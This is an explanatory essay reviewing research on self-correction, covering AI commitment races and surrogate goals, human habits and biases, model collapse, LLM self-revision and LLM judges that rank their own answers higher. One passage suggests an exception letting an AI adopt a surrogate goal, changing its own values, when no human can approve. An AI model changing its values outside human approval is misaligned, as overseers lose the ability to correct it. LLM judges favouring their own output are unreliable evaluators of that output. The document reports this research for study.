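One way to prevent crashes is to delay when commitments become binding. Under one proposal, agents would commit through a shared system, such as a blockchain, that records the time of each commitment and makes it binding a minute later. Suppose Alice commits to going straight one second into the game, and Bob does the same a second later, before seeing her commitment. Because Bob committed second, he can make his final decision conditional on hers, withdrawing his commitment unless she withdraws hers. She keeps hers, so he swerves. Final decisions stay secret until the minute is up, so that agents can't race to finalise theirs first.

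The system works only if agents can't easily commit themselves in other ways. It couldn't stop an AI from privately editing its own code, or from predicting another's decision before any official record exists. Kokotajlo has suggested a more cautious first edit that an agent could make by itself. After this edit, the agent would keep learning but avoid thinking in detail about what hostile agents might do until it had found a good way to bargain.

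Waiting also has a downside, because some good agreements are possible only while both sides are uncertain. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives the example of the United States and China, each with an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage from advanced AI. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each country cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, it values this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so an agreement to take 5,000 each is far better for both. Once one side has a 95 per cent chance of winning, its gamble is worth about 6,300 units to it, so it will refuse an equal split.

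This doesn't justify rushing into one-sided threats, because both countries would know and agree to the terms. But the agreement might be hard to enforce once one side could take everything, and it could lock in a bad decision if the countries haven't had time to think it through.

### Is the problem easy for a superintelligence?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that artificial superintelligences won't face much time pressure. An agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before simulating the other agent closely enough to read that agent's commitment, and doesn't use so much computing power that others can't read its own. Two agents could therefore refuse to look at each other while they carefully choose demands that are likely to be compatible.

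Suppose two agents are dividing a pie and each demands 51 per cent. Under the proposed rule, each destroys whatever the other has above 49 per cent, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent, so little is lost when their demands add up to slightly more than the whole pie. The punishment is meant to stop either agent from demanding 70 per cent in the hope of meeting one that asks for only 30.

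But larger overlaps leave both agents with much less. If both demand 60 per cent, the same rule leaves each with 20, and if both demand two-thirds, they get nothing. The solution therefore works only if the agents guess each other's demands fairly accurately, which is difficult if they have different ideas of fairness.

The author soon found a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its rule and give in to anyone who made an unbreakable demand before knowing about the exception. The exception seems harmless, because it can't have encouraged those demands. But if enough agents reason this way, anyone who makes an unbreakable demand without thinking first will win, and the commitment race begins again. The author still thinks the rule might keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster, but now accepts that commitment races may remain a serious problem.

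### Reducing the cost of failed bargaining

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. It doesn't require them to agree on what is fair. For example, they could make the same demands as before but agree to simulate a war if they can't reach a deal, and accept its result instead of fighting a real one.

In the bargaining example, suppose each agent has an even chance of winning the simulated war, and the winner gets what it demanded while the loser gets the most that is still possible. The payoffs are (2/3, 2/3) if the first agent wins and (1/2, 1) if the second wins. On average, the first gets about 0.58 and the second about 0.83, whereas a real war would have left both with nothing.

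Another method is to give a successor a surrogate goal. An AI that fears threats against its factories could build a successor that cares slightly more about protecting a worthless statue. Blackmailers would then do better to threaten the statue, and if they carried out the threat, the factories would survive. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it the following year.

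A drawback of both methods is that agents may demand more when failure is less harmful. DiGiovanni therefore expects agents to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage others to raise their demands, but it is unclear how to test for that. For example, an agent might demand 60 per cent whether or not its counterpart takes part, but it might have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would refuse. Agents might also disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to use.

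DiGiovanni and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, each agent will prefer to take part. Their proof assumes that the agents commit independently and can verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can verify only afterwards. It gives efficient ways to check, in some cases, whether a safe Pareto improvement exists, and proves that the problem is computationally hard in others.

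A surrogate goal may work only if the AI adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise, the AI will have set its demands when it had nothing to lose from threats against the statue. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks that AIs or people might accidentally rule them out first. His 2026 agenda includes testing whether current models recommend commitments that would rule them out, and he reports that models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

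Even a sensible safety rule could have this effect. Developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve a surrogate goal, the AI could not adopt one. DiGiovanni suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human.

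## What people correct on reflection and what they do not

The agents in earlier sections can usually change any part of themselves they want to. People have weaker tools. They can reconsider a choice, practise a different response, avoid a temptation or pay someone to hold them to a plan. Psychologists and economists have tested all of these, so there is evidence about which flaws people correct when given the chance, and some evidence about why they keep the others.

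### Habits that outlast their reasons

A habit usually begins as a way of getting something. Someone buys popcorn at the cinema because it tastes good, and after enough visits, being there prompts them to eat it. In *Habits*, Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006) describe habits as tendencies to repeat a response automatically when a cue that accompanied it in the past appears. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) give the example of a professor who heads for the door he has used for years, although he knows it has recently closed for renovations. He changes course only when he realises his mistake.

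A change of goal may have little effect because the cue triggers the act directly. Rats that have pressed a lever for food long enough keep pressing it even after experimenters pair the food with a toxin.

Lally and colleagues, in *How Are Habits Formed* (2010), asked 96 volunteers to repeat a simple act, such as drinking a glass of water, after the same daily cue for 84 days. They estimated that the act took a median of 66 days to become about as automatic as it was going to get, with a range of 18 to 254 days. Estimates above 84 days are extrapolations.

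In *The pull of the past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) tested whether people would keep following a habit when they had a clear reason to stop. They gave each of 98 people at a campus cinema a box of popcorn that was either an hour or seven days old, then showed them 15 minutes of film trailers. Another 60 people ate the same popcorn in a meeting room while watching music videos. In a second experiment, 89 people at the cinema ate from boxes with a handle on one side, which made them eat with either their usual hand or the other one.

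The table shows how much more or less stale popcorn people ate than fresh popcorn, in percentage points of the box. A strong habit means the person reported often eating popcorn at the cinema.

| | Weak habit | Strong habit |
|---|---|---|
| Cinema | 30 less | 10 less |
| Meeting room | 11 less | 23 less |
| Cinema, usual hand | 12 less | 9 more |
| Cinema, other hand | no difference | 13 less |

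People with strong habits disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else did, but at the cinema they ate about 63 per cent of the box whether it was fresh or stale. In the meeting room, or with their non-dominant hand, they ate less of the stale popcorn. The samples were small, so the gaps of 10 and 9 points for strong habits at the cinema could easily be due to chance, and the gap of 13 points with the non-dominant hand could just possibly be too. The best evidence for the pattern is that it appeared in both experiments.

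The stale-popcorn eaters did not approve of their habit, so it is like a fear of flying that someone disowns but can't remove. People can work around a habit by changing the cue that triggers it or making the act awkward. Neal and colleagues suggest that dieters try eating with their non-dominant hand, and cite studies in which people began to act on their goals again after moving house.

An agent with full access to its own workings could delete the link between being in a cinema and eating popcorn, but it would first have to notice the link. If it stores thousands of quick responses to save computation, it will have to recheck them whenever its goals change, and it may decide that most aren't worth the effort.

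### How Savage corrected himself

Access is less of a problem when two of a person's own choices conflict, because the person can see both and change either. The most famous case began in Paris in May 1952, when the economist Maurice Allais asked Leonard Savage to choose between imaginary gambles. Savage was about to publish his axioms for expected utility theory, and his answers violated one of them.

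We can describe the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, since it made him rich for certain. He also preferred Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, since a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 seemed better than an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. Many people make the same two choices, and this pattern is the Allais paradox. If $u$ is the person's utility function and $u(0)=0$, the first choice implies that

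$$0.11\,u(500{,}000)>0.10\,u(2{,}500{,}000),$$

and the second implies the opposite. No utility function allows both, although the risk-weighted theory described earlier does.

Allais had presented the gambles as lists of prizes and probabilities. When Savage later laid them out by ticket, he saw that tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in both gambles of each pair. If he ignored those tickets, the two choices became identical. Under the sure-thing principle, such tickets shouldn't affect the choice. Expected utility theorists often use a closely related principle called independence. Savage switched to Gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his first answer.

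Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, ask what made Savage's first preference an error. He formed it when he looked at a list of probabilities, then formed a different one when he looked at a table of tickets, and he kept the second because he approved of that way of looking at the problem. He hadn't misread the gambles or lost his self-control. Someone else could follow every step, notice the contradiction, and keep the first preference. Someone who switched to Gamble 3 might switch back the next time they saw the gambles as a list.

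In Savage's own analogy, as with the academic's circular preferences, a man can find an inconsistency without learning which preference to drop. He is buying a car for $2,134.56 and is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85 because the difference seems trifling. Then he reflects that if he already had the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio. Savage thought the man's mistake was wanting the radio, but the man could instead conclude that he is too reluctant to spend small sums.

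### Reading the arguments

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. Dietrich and colleagues report that 59 per cent of the 29 participants made Allais's pair of choices. Those participants then read an argument for the sure-thing principle by a fictional Dr S, while the rest read an argument against it by a fictional Dr A. Most people in both groups kept their original choices, and Dr A's argument was slightly more persuasive.

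The sample was tiny and the choices were hypothetical. But a later version with 147 people, who received real money based on one of their choices, gave a similar result. Initially, 60 people broke the sure-thing principle, and 32 of them stopped doing so after reading the argument for it. Of the 87 who had followed the principle, 33 broke it after reading Allais's argument against it. The total number who broke it therefore went from 60 to 61.

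Those totals don't show that the kind of violation changed. Before the arguments, people broke the principle in both directions about equally often. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations were in the direction that Allais had defended. The opposite pattern is to take the risk when the alternative is safe, but choose the safer option when both are risky. Almost nobody defends it, and most people who had chosen that way gave it up. Reflection seems to have reduced the violations that people couldn't justify while increasing those they could.

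### Revising choices to fit a rule

Nielsen and Rehbeck's conclusion in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) sounds much closer to Savage's. They first showed 110 people, mostly students, six rules of rational choice as simple diagrams. For each rule, participants could let it make a later choice for them or make that choice themselves. About 85 per cent accepted each rule, but only about 10 per cent accepted the control rules, deliberately silly opposites such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A".

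The participants then chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. People who had accepted a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Accepting a rule therefore didn't help people follow it.

Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed each person every conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices. People could change their choices, give up the rule, do both or do nothing. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of the 468 conflicts, gave up the rule in 13 per cent, and left both as they were in 37 per cent.

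These averages combine very different principles, as the following figures show.

| Rule | Changed choices to fit | Gave up rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |

The first rule requires that if you pick an option from a set of three, you also pick it when one of the others is missing. Independence requires that if you prefer one lottery to another, you still prefer it when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. People violate independence in the Allais paradox, and they fixed only about a third of their violations of it. When Nielsen and Rehbeck tested independence online with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit it in 31 per cent of conflicts, and changed them to fit its silly opposite at the same rate.

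Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data one rule at a time. They found that people were clearly more willing to change their choices to follow the rule than to follow its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. Their new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, with a smaller effect. For some other rules, the original study has too few data to tell. For example, only seven conflicts involved the opposite of the rule that you should always make the same choice between the same two lotteries.

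The results of the two sets of experiments differ less than their conclusions suggest. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants corrected about a third of their violations of independence, the principle both sets tested, while about half of the people who read Savage's argument stopped violating it. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts violations and the second counts people. Neither experiment shows that most people who violate independence have made a mistake. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues likewise conclude that random error can't explain choices of Allais's kind.

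### Mistakes and deliberate violations

Perhaps people don't correct some violations because the rules are hard to understand. Bayle and colleagues favour this explanation, since people were least likely to revise when a rule involved mixing lotteries. Tiredness may also contribute. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment in which making your own choice cost a dollar, people left 33 per cent of conflicts unchanged at their first opportunity to revise and 65 per cent at their last.

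In the online experiment, people who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection weren't more likely to correct themselves. Participants who scored below average changed their choices to fit the independence rule about twice as often as they gave up the rule (36 against 17 per cent), while those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. Some of the apparent corrections may therefore come from people who trusted the rule more than their own judgment.

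People may also have good reasons to break a rule. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, used lotteries in which avoiding regret could be such a reason. In one pair, lottery A pays €30 with a 20 per cent chance, €9 with a 42 per cent chance and otherwise nothing. Lottery B pays €30 with the same chance but €9 with only a 38 per cent chance. A has better odds, but a single random number decides both prizes, and for a fifth of the possible numbers A pays nothing while B pays €30. Someone might choose B to avoid the regret of missing the €30 in those cases.

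Herweg and colleagues also removed the silly rules, because these could have made the sensible ones look more attractive. They let people review together all the choices a rule applied to, including those that followed it. Acceptance of the four rules they tested now ranged from 40 to 83 per cent. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person finally accepted the rule and changed their choices to fit it, and as intentional if the person finally rejected the rule and kept breaking it. Among the 237 people in the main analysis, about 70 per cent of the violations classified either way were intentional.

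The exception was the rule that you should never choose a lottery when another gives you a better chance of reaching every prize level. Here mistakes and intentional violations were about equally common. Herweg and colleagues didn't test independence, and they left out cases that were hard to interpret, such as people who accepted a rule and still broke it. Still, their results make it hard to assume that people would want to fix every violation.

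An agent with full access to its own workings could find all its inconsistencies, check each against the rule without getting tired, and understand rules that confuse people. It should therefore correct most of the violations that come from confusion. But it couldn't learn from that access whether avoiding regret is a mistake or something worth giving something else up for.

### Second choices and repeated trades

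Some inconsistencies disappear without any argument if people have time to choose again. *Fast then slow* (Crosetto and Gaudeul, 2023) studies the attraction effect, in which adding a decoy makes a similar but better option more popular. For example, if a small jar of jam is cheap and a large jar is expensive, adding a medium jar at the same price as the large one may lead people to buy the large jar, although nobody wants the medium one.

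Crosetto and Gaudeul found that people often quickly chose the option the decoy resembled and then changed their minds. With enough time and incentives, the decoy's effect fell to zero in one experiment and to about a third of its peak in another. It stayed large only when the two main options were equally valuable, because people were no worse off following the decoy and so had no reason to correct its influence.

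Other inconsistencies could cost a person money if someone exploited them. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Slovic and Lichtenstein) reports three experiments in which people chose between a bet with a high chance of winning and a bet with a larger prize. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the other one.

Suppose someone values the bet with the larger prize at $5 and the safer bet at $3, but would choose the safer bet if offered both. A trader could sell them the first bet for $5, swap it for the safer one, and buy it back for $3. The person would again hold neither bet and would have lost $2.

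When Chu and Chu (1990) exploited people in this way, the reversals usually stopped after about three transactions. These people lost by their own standards and could see the loss. But the effect of market experience depends on the market. Cox and Grether (1996) found that reversals faded in repeated auctions with competition and feedback, whereas Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found that market experience could also create new inconsistencies. People may learn to avoid a particular loss without becoming consistent in their preferences generally.

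### Biases that hide from inspection

In all these experiments, the researchers found the inconsistency and showed it to the participants. People are much worse at finding their own biases. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross asked students how much various biases affected them and how much the same biases affected the average American. The students thought they were less biased.

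Students also rated their own personal qualities, and most rated themselves above average. They then read that people tend to do this. Only about a quarter of those who had rated themselves above average accepted that the bias had affected their ratings. Most of the others said their ratings were accurate, and some thought they had been too modest.

One explanation is that people use different evidence to judge bias in themselves and in others. They judge other people's bias from behaviour, but look for their own by examining their thoughts. Because they can't find a bias that works outside awareness this way, they conclude that they are objective.

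Intelligence doesn't seem to reduce the bias blind spot, the tendency to notice biases in other people more readily than in oneself. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that people who scored higher on cognitive tests had a blind spot at least as large as everyone else's.

Professional training in careful reasoning does not guarantee protection from biased judgment either. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave professional philosophers and other academics moral dilemmas in different orders and wordings. In one kind of dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person or pushes one person into its path. Many people judge diverting the trolley more harshly if they have just considered the push.

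The order and wording of the cases influenced philosophers as much as other academics, even philosophers who said they were experts on these issues or had held a stable opinion beforehand. Making participants wait and think about other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effects. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order of the cases could affect which general moral principles philosophers later endorsed. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct their judgments by comparing them with their principles, since the same bias may have shaped both.

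Each philosopher saw the cases in only one order, so none could have detected the order effect by introspection. The researchers detected it by comparing groups. An agent that can copy itself could run the same test by giving one copy the push case first and another the diversion case first. If the copies disagreed, the agent would know that the order had influenced at least one of them. It would still have to decide which answer to keep, and it might not think to test for order at all.

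### When a fear supplies its own evidence

Testing a belief may not correct it if the belief affects how the person interprets the test. Someone who is terrified of dogs may sit in a room with a friendly dog and come out more frightened. They see a playful jump as an attack, and the visit becomes one more bad experience with dogs. Some writers call a belief like this a trapped prior.

A simple model shows when the trap closes. Suppose the danger a person experiences, on a scale from 0 to 10, is

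$$w\,e+(1-w)\,r+p,$$

where $e$ is the danger they expect, $r$ is the danger that the dog's behaviour really suggests, $w$ is the weight they give to expectation, and $p$ is the extra unpleasantness of panicking. Let $e$ be 8, $r$ be 1 and $w$ be 0.9. Without panic, the person experiences a danger of 7.3. This is far too high, but it is lower than they expected, so repeated meetings will slowly reduce the fear. If panic adds 1, they experience 8.3, and the fear grows.

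In this model, a strong expectation slows correction by itself and prevents it only when combined with panic. This fits how therapists commonly treat phobias. For a fear of dogs, they start with something mild, such as pictures, and move on to a real dog only when the patient can look at the pictures calmly.

Someone who reasons by Bayes' rule can't be trapped in this way, because they count the prior only once. The frightened person uses the fear to decide what the dog did and then treats the result as new evidence for the fear, which counts the prior twice. The dogmatic agent that Leike and Hutter described would instead read the evidence correctly, but it never runs the test.

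Political beliefs may work similarly even without panic. In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same pair of studies, one on each side. Both groups thought the study that agreed with them was better, and both said afterwards they were more convinced. It can be reasonable to distrust a study because its result is surprising, but people who discount a study for disagreeing with them shouldn't then count the remaining evidence as new support for their view.

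An agent with complete records could store what the dog did separately from its interpretation, and go back to the original record if it suspected that its expectations had distorted the interpretation. People lack this option because they mostly remember the frightening version. This won't help if the agent keeps only its conclusions to save space, or reinterprets the original record with the same faulty procedure.

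### Training that works

Training can reduce biases that reflection often fails to remove. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge and colleagues had people play a computer game or watch a video about several common biases, including the bias blind spot and the tendency to look for evidence that confirms what you already think. The game, which gave players practice and personal feedback on their mistakes, reduced the biases by at least 32 per cent immediately and by at least 24 per cent two months or more later. The videos also reduced them, but usually by less.

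Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether such training changes how people reason outside the training itself. They gave business students a case to solve in one of their ordinary courses, without telling them it was connected to the training. Students who had already played the game were less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis.

The philosophers had to judge for themselves whether they were biased, while the players received feedback from people who already knew the right answers. This may explain much of the difference, though nobody has compared the two directly on the same biases. Such feedback is easiest to give when answers are easy to check. A game's designers cannot score someone's attitude to regret, or their decision about whether to divert the trolley, without assuming which answer is right.

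### Paying to be held to a plan

People who can't remove a flaw may still be able to limit the damage. Someone with present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards, can use a commitment device that makes a plan harder to abandon. People who are unaware of their bias see no need for such devices, so demand for them might indicate how many people know they have it.

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered 710 customers an account they couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Although the account paid no extra interest, 202 customers (28 per cent) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account than in a control group. Women who had seemed more impatient about immediate rewards than about later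 ones were especially likely to accept, which suggests that some of them knew they needed the restriction.

Other results are less encouraging. When Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers a contract under which they would lose their own money if they failed to quit, only 11 per cent signed. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2020) found that 55 per cent of savers defaulted on a plan even though they had chosen both the plan and the penalty for breaking it. They may have known they had a problem but underestimated it. If so, a weak commitment is worse than none, because the person breaks the plan anyway and also pays the penalty.

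Buying a commitment device may not even show that someone knows about a problem. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Carrera and colleagues offered gym members some contracts that penalised them for going too rarely and others that penalised them for going too often. About half of the people who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less, though hardly anyone needs protection from exercising too much. Whether people signed had little to do with how present-biased they were or thought they were, and telling them more about the bias reduced demand for the contracts. Many who signed may have misunderstood the offer or liked the sound of it.

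An agent that could run an accurate copy of itself could work out how much commitment it needs instead of guessing. The hyperbolic agent that plans to wait for 100 units could simulate day 10, see the copy take the 60, and test penalties to find the smallest one that makes the copy wait. On day 10 it values the larger reward at 33 and the smaller one at 60, so any immediate penalty above 27 for taking the smaller reward would be enough. A person who guessed 20 would still take the 60 and would also lose 20 to the penalty.

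## Language models trained on or corrected by their own output

A language model that trains on its own output goes through much the same steps as a chain of learners in which each one teaches the next. Cognitive scientists call this iterated learning. Each learner sees some data, picks a hypothesis about what produced them, and uses that hypothesis to generate data for the next learner. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) used the idea to study how languages change as people pass them on. Someone with a trapped fear of dogs counts the fear twice, once as a belief and once as evidence. In a chain of learners, a belief they all share can count again at every step.

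Griffiths and Kalish assume that all the learners start with the same prior and use Bayes' rule to compute a posterior probability for each hypothesis. If each learner then picks a hypothesis at random with those probabilities, the chance that a learner holds a given hypothesis will equal its prior probability in the long run, whatever data the first learner saw. The proof requires that the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other, which a little noise in the data makes possible. The first data mainly affect the next few learners, while the prior affects every learner in the chain.

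For example, suppose the shared prior gives hypothesis A a probability of 80 per cent and hypothesis B 20 per cent. Each learner sees one signal from its teacher, which correctly indicates the teacher's hypothesis 70 per cent of the time. A learner that sees a signal for B will still give A a probability of

$$\frac{0.8\times0.3}{0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.7}\approx0.63,$$

and one that sees a signal for A will give it 0.90. If the first teacher holds B, the first learner therefore picks A with a probability of $0.3\times0.90+0.7\times0.63$, or about 71 per cent. For the second learner the figure is 79 per cent, and from the third onwards it is 80. If the first teacher holds A, the figures are 82 per cent and then 80.

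Suppose each learner always picks the more likely hypothesis. A remains more likely even after a signal for B, so every learner picks A and the chain goes to 100:0 in one step, even though each learner began by giving B a 20 per cent chance. But if the signals were right 90 per cent of the time, these learners would pick whichever hypothesis the signal favoured. The chain would then spend half its time on each hypothesis, and the 80:20 prior would have no effect.

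New evidence from the world can counteract the prior. Suppose B is true, and each learner that picks at random also sees one signal from the world. If each signal is right 70 per cent of the time, the long-run share of learners that hold A falls from 80 to 72 per cent. With ten signals per learner, it falls to 24 per cent.

### Ten generations of self-training

A language model has no explicit prior, but its design and earlier training make some patterns easier to learn than others. If these tendencies work like a prior, a model that repeatedly trains on its own output should drift towards the easier patterns. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, by Ren, Guo and colleagues, applies the theory of iterated learning to this case. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses iterated learning deliberately, to find out what a model's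 priors are.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested the prediction on two small models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them for the next generation. Some runs started with ordinary text and others with artificial text that had perfectly regular grammar. One measure was how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Human writing scores about 0.43 on this measure. The results for LLaMA-2 were as follows.

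| Starting text | Passages kept for training | Score at start | Score after ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Regular | All | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary | Random 70% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary | Best 70% | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The first two chains started far apart and ended close together, as the theory predicts. The models lost rare patterns first. The rarest quarter of grammatical constructions kept 32 per cent of their original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88 per cent. By the third generation, uncommon irregular verbs were becoming regular, with "wringed" replacing "wrung", but the common form "went" mostly survived all ten generations. Researchers call this loss of quality and variety model collapse.

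The theory doesn't explain why scores in the first two chains rose until the third generation before falling. Guo and colleagues suggest that repeated learning at first favours regular patterns, but that a language degenerates if nothing rewards communication. In the last chain, a larger model supplied that reward by selecting passages that were consistent, answered questions and survived being summarised. Random selection had almost no effect, so the improvement came from the larger model's judgment and not from using less text.

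Preventing model collapse may not stop a bias from growing. Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification* tested GPT-2, a much older model, on American political news and found that its output became more right-leaning with each round of self-training. The bias grew even with methods that controlled collapse.

### Which errors the loop removes

Most systems that learn from their own output do more than copy it. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri et al., 2026) describes a loop in which a model generates data, selects the best examples, trains on them and refines its answers, with automatic evaluation throughout. What happens to a flaw depends mainly on whether the evaluation can detect it.

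Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 60 are right, 30 contain careless slips and 10 are based on a misconception. The same model then judges them. Because it still has the misconception, it rejects only the answers with slips and keeps the other 70. Accuracy rises from 60 per cent to 86 per cent in the selected data, but the misconception's share of the answers also rises, from 10 per cent to 14. If the model is retrained on these answers and produces new ones in the same proportions, another round will change nothing, because the judge will approve every answer.

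An outside check can remove the misconception. A proof checker, a program that tests each step of a formal proof against fixed rules, doesn't depend on what the model believes. Neither does a unit test, which runs a piece of code and compares the result with the correct one. But these checks can catch only the errors they test for. A valid proof may prove the wrong statement, and code that passes every test may fail on an input nobody tried.

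*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, says that the quality of the evaluator limits how much a model can improve by learning from or correcting its own output. The problem is older than language models. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, could rewrite its own problem-solving rules, but *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that it relied heavily on its user to remove the bad ones.

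### Second thoughts without new information

A model can also revise an answer without retraining. In intrinsic self-correction, it rereads its first answer and may change it, without new outside information. Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that this often failed to improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

More recent results depend on the task. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 models whose weights are public. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a text, 10 of 28 on school mathematics, and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. If a model starts with accuracy $a$, repairs a share $r$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $h$ of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

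$$(1-a)\,r-a\,h.$$

Self-correction with the same repair rate can therefore raise a weak model's accuracy and lower a strong one's. Llama-3.1-70B got 89 per cent of the yes-or-no questions right at first. It repaired 35 per cent of its errors and spoiled only 5.4 per cent of its right answers, but it had so many right answers that its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points. It would have broken even if it had spoiled 4.2 per cent. With the same repair rate, a model that started at 99 per cent would break even at about 0.35 per cent.

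On the mathematics problems, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B also corrected 35 per cent of its wrong answers and changed 19 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose by 25.5 percentage points, because only 17 per cent of its first answers were right. This model usually does far better on such problems when it writes out its reasoning, so part of the gain may come from the extra reasoning rather than from noticing mistakes.

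The best evidence in favour of self-correction comes from problems whose answers are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles that required satisfying a set of conditions at once. A solution can be very hard to find, but checking one only means going through the conditions. Revision removed about 66 per cent of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1 per cent of all its answers from right to wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 76 to 94 per cent. Pooled across all the models, the results improved with revision on every benchmark in the study.

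Gains on other tasks were smaller, especially for the strongest model. On a set of difficult reasoning problems, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 80.9 to 82.3 per cent. Revision lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score in the word game Codenames, where players give one-word clues. The model replaced its first clue with a new one on about 99 per cent of turns, so it was hardly choosing between the two.

Stronger models may gain less from self-correction partly because their remaining errors are harder for them to detect. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as the more accurate DeepSeek. It suggests that stronger models make deeper errors, like the misconception that remained after the first round in the example above. This comparison covers few models, some of them old.

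The research review in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026) still describes self-correction as limited without outside feedback. Neither Zhang nor Stav and colleagues tested the leading models of late 2026, which might do better. But highly accurate models have many right answers to spoil and few wrong ones to fix, so routine revision is less likely to help them unless they rarely change right answers to wrong ones.

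### Judges that prefer their own answers

Developers often use a language model to grade other models' output or its own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested the fairness of eight recent models as judges, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered 620 real questions from doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written each one.

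A model might rank its own answer first because that answer is the best, so the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places, and smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B, at 0.32. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99 per cent of competing answers, but the other models also ranked them highly, so its bias was only about one place.

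Hiding the authors' names did not reduce the average bias in a subset of 200 questions. It was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. The judges seem to respond to something in the answers themselves, perhaps their style or way of reasoning.

These rankings don't prove that the judges are wrong, because doctors have not finished rating the answers. A model that writes the best answer it can by its own standards may well rate that answer highly when it judges by the same standards. Lewis's immodest methods rate themselves highly for a similar reason, whether or not they are good.

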